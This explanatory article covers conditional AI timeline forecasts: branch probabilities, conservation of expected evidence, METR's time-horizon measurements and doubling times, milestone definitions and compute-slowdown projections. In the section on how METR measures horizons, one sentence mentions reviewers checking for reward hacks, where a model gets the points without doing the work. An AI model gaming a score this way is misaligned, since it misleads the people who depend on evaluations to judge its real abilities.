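# Conditional AI timelines: how benchmark trends and AI-accelerated research move forecast dates

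## What a conditional timeline forecast says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as writing all of a company's software or outdoing human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Forecasters usually give it as a probability by a date, such as "50% by 2029". A conditional timeline adds an assumption, as in "50% by 2029 if the current trend continues". The assumption may concern how fast AI models improve on tests, how much AI helps the people who build it, how much computing power companies can buy, or whether governments and companies decide to slow down.

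A forecaster who gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2029 has already allowed for the chance that the trend breaks, while one who gives it 50% if the trend continues hasn't said whether it will, and may even think that unlikely. To calculate the overall probability from the conditional one, you also need the chance that the trend continues and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2029 if it doesn't. If those are 70% and 10%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The overall probability can also be higher than the conditional one, because a trend can break by getting steeper.

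### The branches behind a single number

Suppose a forecaster considers two scenarios for AI progress, one fast and one slow, and wants to estimate the probability of reaching some milestone by the end of 2028.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of the milestone in that branch | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Slow | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Overall | 100% | | 34% |

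The forecaster publishes 34%, which doesn't match the forecast for either branch. The forecast moves to 70% or 10% when the forecaster learns which branch the world is in. The forecaster's other opinions stay the same, even if a jump from 34% to 70% within a month can look like panic.

The overall 34% also doesn't show how much the forecast depends on the branch, so two people can agree on it and still react very differently to the same evidence. A second forecaster might give the milestone 37% in the fast branch and 32% in the slow one, which also comes to 34%. Learning which branch is correct would barely change this person's forecast.

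A forecast given as a single date may also not make clear what kind of date it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in that year. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing its old modal year (the single most likely year) with a new median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%), and so reporting a bigger change of mind than had happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, already had a median of 2028 when it came out. The newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had calculated from the assumptions of a colleague, Eli Lifland. Sometimes a date comes without a clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear how likely the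 AI company Anthropic thought its own prediction was, though it notes that phrases like "we expect" suggest more than 50%.

### What news is allowed to do

In the example, the forecaster has a 40% chance of ending up at 70% and a 60% chance of ending up at 10%. Those possible later figures average out to today's 34%, and they have to. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive the general result from the law of total probability. For any signal that may or may not turn up:

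chance today = (chance of the signal × chance of the milestone given the signal) + (chance of no signal × chance of the milestone given no signal)

If one of the two later figures is higher than today's, the other must be lower. So a forecaster who would shorten a timeline after seeing a signal must lengthen it if the signal doesn't appear.

The two moves need not be the same size. Metodiev and colleagues give the example of an analyst who is unsure whether a process behaves like a fair coin or has some unknown bias. After five successes in a row, the analyst puts the probability of bias at 84%. A sixth success, which is about 80% likely, would raise that to 90%, while a failure, which is about 20% likely, would lower it to 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out.

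Evidence rarely shows for certain which branch is true. Suppose our first forecaster is waiting for a test result that has an 80% chance of appearing if the fast branch is true and a 20% chance if the slow branch is true. The overall chance of seeing the result is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%. If it appears, the probability of the fast branch rises from 40% to 73%, and the probability of the milestone rises from 34% to about 54%. If it doesn't appear, those probabilities fall to 14% and about 19%. The forecast moves less than it would if the forecaster learned the true branch, but it must still be able to move in either direction.

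Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the error with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee witnessed. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, but also if she stayed, because they said the devil had held her there. Someone who heard about only one trial would have heard only one of these arguments and might have found it reasonable.

The rule became relevant in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked what they had expected METR to find. How far each forecaster should have moved depends on the answer. Someone who had been 90% sure of the finding should have moved very little. The AI Futures Project had more reason to move, because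 even its most aggressive model run, from August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the project now inferred. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". To test that charge, we would need to ask each forecaster how much later their date would have become if METR had found no speed-up.

### Two drivers and the units that measure them

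These forecasts depend mostly on benchmark trends and on how much AI contributes to AI research. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. If scores have risen steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when they will reach a level that seems to match the milestone. Better models also help researchers build the next models sooner.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's benchmark trend, then adjusts for factors that could change it. Shortages of chips, money, energy or recruits would slow progress, while AI that automates research would speed it up. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that progress through 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

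The drivers overlap, so a forecaster can easily count one of them twice. If AI already helped produce the last year's gains, the last year's slope includes that help, and multiplying the slope by the measured speed-up counts it again.

The most common benchmark measure in these forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same fitted curve, and that this horizon is always much shorter. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. With a doubling time of four months, an eight-hour horizon would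 grow to 64 hours in a year.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account of METR's findings, Anthropic's models gained about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Unlike an hour of human work, an index point has no meaning by itself, so it is useful for comparing scores or rates.

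Effective compute measures what goes into a model by multiplying training compute (the number of computing operations used to train it) by software efficiency (how much capability each unit of training compute yields). If a company trains with ten times as many operations and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows twentyfold. Forecasters like the measure because it puts bigger data centres and better methods on one scale.

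Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work. People often confuse it with the pace of progress. In Tadepalli's example, a review of METR's findings took eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full working week without it, an uplift of about five. Tadepalli adds that this was one burst of work and that it would be wrong to claim a factor of five for the whole job.

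The pace of progress is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, expressed as a multiple of an earlier rate. For example, going from 15 index points a year to 29 is a pace of about 1.9. The multiple is meaningful only if the earlier rate is specified. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period for METR's estimate, whereas AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

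A given labour uplift normally yields a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. Researchers who write code five times faster still have to wait for their experiments to run, and those experiments need computing power (experiment compute). This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress as far more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employee productivity. New staff or more chips can also raise the pace, so forecasters interested in AI-accelerated research need to know how much of the gain came from AI as well as the total.

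### Which milestone the date belongs to

The AI Futures Project's forecasts use a series of milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI for which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. To progress from AC to SAR, AI needs research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those outside AI research.

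AC and SAR are defined by what a company would rather give up. Human engineers could still be doing useful work when AC arrives, as long as the company would rather lose them than the AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had earlier defined a SAR differently, as a system that could do the best human AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. SAR forecasts made in 2025 and in late 2026 are therefore about slightly different events.

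No benchmark score is known to mark the arrival of AC either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does.

People can seem to disagree about timelines when they are only forecasting different milestones. Around the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was the middle of 2032 for AC and the start of 2035 for TED-AI. If those dates were attributed to two different people and the milestones left out, they would look like a disagreement of two and a half years. The gap can be much larger in surveys. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers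 to deploy the machines.

Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was December 2030, four years earlier than Lifland's for the same milestone.

The step from SAR to TED-AI is also a conditional forecast, and people disagree about it. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly, since a SAR can build better AI. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute this link, because AI may need data from fields outside AI research that even clever AI research can't produce. Two people could both respond properly to evidence about AI research, raising their chance of a SAR by some date from 30% to 60%, and still have very different forecasts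 for TED-AI. If one thinks TED-AI would follow within a few months in 80% of cases and the other thinks 10%, the first person's chance of reaching TED-AI through a SAR by that slightly later date rises from 24% to 48%, and the second's from 3% to 6%.

### Conditions that somebody chooses

A forecast can depend on conditions about the world, such as a trend holding, or on conditions about people's choices. Many of the shortest timelines include a condition of the second kind, that nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Leaving out those words changes the forecast. For example, someone might give a milestone a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and think a slowdown 25% likely. Their overall probability would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 ×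 10% = 47.5%, so they could no longer say that the milestone will "probably" arrive.

Companies' choices also make conditional forecasts harder to score. Lifland and colleagues published theirs with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies paused and no SAR came in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

For anyone who can choose whether to bring it about, the condition is the useful part of a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a bare 20% chance of an event about whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend asking how timelines differ under different strategies. The answer can mislead if the condition is itself a sign that the milestone is near. Companies might slow down because their newest models had become alarmingly capable, for example, so the chance of reaching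 the milestone *given that* a slowdown occurs could be higher than the chance if a government imposed one tomorrow. The official needs the second probability, but a forecaster who only sorts imagined futures by whether a slowdown took place will be estimating the first.

The two kinds of condition also overlap. A benchmark trend continues partly because companies keep deciding to spend enormous sums on chips and staff, so a forecaster who writes "if the trend holds" is usually assuming those decisions too.

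## From a benchmark slope to a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, you can calculate when it will reach the length a milestone requires from three numbers: the current horizon, the required horizon, and the doubling time.

time to milestone = doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three doublings, because 80 ÷ 10 = 8 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

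On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The table applies both doubling times to a working month and a working year.

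| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

In early 2025, METR's extrapolation had time horizons reaching one working month in 2030, according to a later note on the method's limits by one of its main authors at METR. Horizons have since grown faster than that extrapolation assumed, so even the old doubling time now gives mid-2028. A return to the old rate would delay later milestones, but forecasts would still start from a horizon of 27 hours.

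### How METR measures the horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task stands alone, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original set as ranging from jobs that take a person one second to jobs that take 16 hours. A long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

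METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR sets the length of each task to the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

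Each AI model makes six attempts at every task, with software around it that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for reward hacks, where a model gets the points without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^k)

When the task length equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, k, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a k of about 0.8. On that curve, success declines gradually around the 50% horizon, and GPT-5 would complete about 64% of tasks half that long and 36% of tasks twice that long.

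Near the time horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fitting a straight line.

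### How the estimated doubling time fell

The seven-month figure comes from METR's first study, in March 2025. METR noticed even then that growth might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024, though it had few models to judge by. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and calculated the slope again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
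|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new figure for 2019 onwards reuses the old scores of the earliest models.)

The slope depends a good deal on where you start the line and which tasks you use. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which left a set of 228. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. Lower scores for old models and higher scores for recent ones make the line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth even though METR was scoring mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

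November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures for 2023 onwards and 2024 onwards. It supports the faster slope, on harder tasks, but doesn't show that growth has sped up again since January. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, interpreted the faster trend as growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. November's figure counts against that prediction because it still amounts to growth of ten times a year.

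Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used the older slope to make forecasts early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. That slope, the trend since 2019, implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

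Comparing the highest scores from two releases is an unreliable way to check the new slope, because the tasks changed. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January tasks. Going from there to 27 hours in about a year is 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. This could mean that growth was slower than METR estimates, or that Opus 4.5 would have scored lower on November's tasks.

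A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress each time either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a method that doesn't assume difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. That could have made progress look fast around 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were crossing that range. It can't explain rapid growth since early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

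### The November 2026 update

METR needed new tasks because models were failing fewer and fewer of the existing ones. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

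If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A few lucky or unlucky results can then change the estimate a lot. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding more long tasks narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

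Analysis choices also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less, so the correction changed the trend's slope as well as its level.

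Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Getting two human completion times for each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of inventing the tasks. By the time this work is finished, companies may have released models that can do the tasks.

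For the November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 27-hour horizon comes from the ones with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks, where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher.

METR also included open-ended tasks, whose answers can't be checked just by running a program. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and in another, they scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

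The models are nevertheless improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". That rating seems to conflict with the report that none of the designs was useful, though perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass without being one that METR would want to run. Either way, the two ratings don't give a doubling time, which the date formula needs. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was not surprised by the models' weaker results on open-ended tasks, welcomed the new evaluations but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

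The difference matters because companies can train models most easily on tasks that a program can score. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so it could have missed a change. METR's slope therefore bears more directly on the Automated Coder milestone than on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste, a skill much closer to designing a good evaluation than to fixing a bug.

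### Which errors move the date most

An error in either horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, but an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it shifts the date more when the milestone is further away. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 adds about nine months to the wait for a horizon of one working month, and about 21 months to the wait for a horizon of one working year. The next table shows how far changes to the horizons would move a date.

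| Change | Doublings added | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present horizon is 2.3 times too high | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Require a working year instead of a working month | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| Require 4,000 hours instead of 16 | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although people take different amounts of time and some give up. ErnestScribbler found that if METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10%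 in every version of the analysis.

If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the error differs between long and short tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating the growth of the best models' horizons. In its note on limitations, METR raises a similar worry about the longest tasks. Most of their times are estimates, and if those are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

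The choice of starting date for the trend affects the forecast more than the statistical uncertainty in the slope does. For models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. From a time horizon of 27 hours, that interval would put a horizon of one working year 22 to 33 months away. The doubling times from different starting dates, 3.6 and seven months, would put it 22 and 43 months away.

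The 80% row uses the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, about 5.5. If the ratio is the same for today's best models, their 80% horizon is about five hours. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring more reliability mostly delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from a fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. A model's improvement on very hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and *lower* the 80% horizon.

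The required horizon is the number with the least evidence behind it. METR chose a working month partly because new employees tend to start being useful at about that point. In 2025 the AI Futures Project asked forecasters what horizon an AI would need to match the best human coders. One expert's central guess was six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Lifland, whose range went up to 1,200 years, suspected that an AI might need a very long horizon on METR's tidy tasks before it could handle a few months of real work.

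Measuring people doesn't settle the question. By METR's formal definition, the human testers had a time horizon of only about an hour, because many of them gave up on long tasks. The AI Futures Project reasonably attributed this to how long people are willing to spend on artificial problems for modest pay.

Lifland's upper figure of 1,200 years, counted in working hours, is about 16.4 doublings from 27 hours. Exponential growth would reach even that figure in just under five years if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in nearly ten if each takes seven.

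### When each doubling is faster than the last

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. The AI Futures Project argues that later doublings should be easier. People handle long tasks by splitting them into stages, keeping notes, and learning what they need along the way. An AI that had mastered these skills could apply them to a task of almost any length. Going from one second to one day and going from one year to 100,000 years both take about 17 doublings, but the group expects the first jump to require more new skills. METR accepts in its note that there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI with general human abilities might be able to do tasks of any length.

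Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The total time is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

Infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first, so if the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, in November 2029. The AI would then succeed at least half the time on this kind of task, however long the task is, but it wouldn't be infinitely capable.

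The wait for n doublings is T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ (1 − 0.9). The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth and with a curve on which each doubling takes 10% *longer* than the last. All three curves begin at 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 10.3 months |
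| Working year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1,200 working years | 30 months | 59 months | 137 months |
| No finite length is enough | 36 months | never | never |

The choice of curve hardly changes the date for the working month. The first and last columns differ by less than two months, which is smaller than the error from mismeasuring today's horizon. New measurements over the next few months will therefore do little to show which curve is right. For the most demanding milestones, the same choice can change the answer from three years to never. Small changes in how fast the doubling time shrinks also matter. The horizon becomes infinite after 72 months if each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and after 18 months if each takes 80% as long.

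Past data fit both gradual acceleration and a single shift to faster growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time takes between six and seven doublings to fall from seven months to 3.6. But a single change around 2024, when companies began training models heavily on multi-step tasks, could have produced the same two figures, with steady growth before and after. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Most of the evidence for a faster slope has arrived since then.

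One early version of the faster curve failed. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August of that year. The miss is evidence against a curve that steep, but not against one where each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last. METR's note warns that the data provide little evidence about how quickly doubling times shrink, even though this setting can move the Automated Coder date in the AI Futures Model anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

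It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's original suite had no tasks in which the AI talks to a person while working. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year job alone, or that it can do one only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR's note says there is no right interpretation, because the tasks don't define one.

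### Why a 27-hour horizon is not a 27-hour job

A 27-hour horizon does not imply that an AI could finish half the 27-hour jobs a company gave it. METR warns against this reading even for short jobs. Its human testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows the project might work much faster, so a job that takes an experienced employee eight hours could correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale.

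Many jobs also need a success rate well above 50%. METR says in its note that some work, where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If GPT-5's curve held that far, its 98% horizon would be a little over a minute. The real figure could be quite different, since METR would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty, to measure a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

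Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often will probably go wrong in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. To estimate time saved from a horizon, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the job themselves.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Models did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and their results dropped substantially in later work when METR judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Differences between fields are larger still. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gap is a lag of 19 to 24 months.

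AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out two days before METR's update. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on this work, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The type of work may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's agents and the best model METR tested may differ in capability.

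In a similar test, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest claim about the gap. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index and compared them with how the same models performed on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's work and 41 times longer than on Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's new slope.

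The 80% figures may exaggerate the difference. Naam discusses one objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible, even a perfect model can't have an 80% horizon on the full set. The 50% comparison is less sensitive to this problem, and it shows a gap that appears closer to nine than to 33.

Naam also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months is a short period, and employees may give harder jobs to better models, which would hold the success rate down. But slower growth on real work would delay the date more than a lower starting point would. Going from three hours to a working month takes 5.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a working month in August 2028, about a year later than on METR's tasks. At seven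 months per doubling, it would take until spring 2030.

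## What happens to the dates if compute growth or development slows

Time horizons have doubled steadily while AI companies used more and more computing power. Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, finds that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the growth in compute caused the growth in horizons, a forecaster who extends the horizon trend also has to ask how long compute will keep growing at this rate. Five more years at 4.3-fold would mean training runs almost 1,500 times as large as today's.

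Any two things that grow exponentially look related on a chart, though, so you need a model of what compute does, not just the resemblance, to estimate how much horizon growth would slow if compute growth did.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build such a model from two equations. In the first, the horizon depends only on effective compute:

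horizon = F(software efficiency × training compute)

The model initially assumes no particular shape for F, the function that relates effective compute to the horizon. But horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that ten times the effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but very different amounts of compute. In both families, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizon grew somewhat more slowly than this at the highest levels of compute.

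The second equation describes how software efficiency (A) improves with experiment compute (E):

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

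growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, so software efficiency would grow almost as fast as experiment compute. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of horizon = 0.45 × (growth rate of training compute + 0.95 × growth rate of experiment compute)

If a company expands training and experiments at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of the company's total research compute. Suppose this compute has been doubling twice a year and slows to doubling once a year. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 14 months.

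### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesses about chips and prices. For the years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported by The Information, and they assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after that. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

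If compute growth never slowed, the seven-month trend would bring a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029. The slowdown moves that to 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so it has more growth left when the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

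OpenAI could also keep its own compute growing for a while after the world's supply slowed, by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the company was using 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But going from an eighth of the supply to all of it would be an eightfold increase, and growth of 4.3-fold a year would use that up in less than a year and a half.

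### What horizons have done since

The assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate has fit the data poorly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised tasks in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have taken the best models to about 16 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours on harder tasks that month. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports earlier accelerations, of 90% in its capabilities index in April 2024 and 40% in METR's time horizon that October.

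This doesn't show that a compute slowdown would be harmless. Under OpenAI's plans, compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028, so the forecasts with and without the slowdown hardly differ for 2026, and nobody has yet been able to test the prediction on which they disagree.

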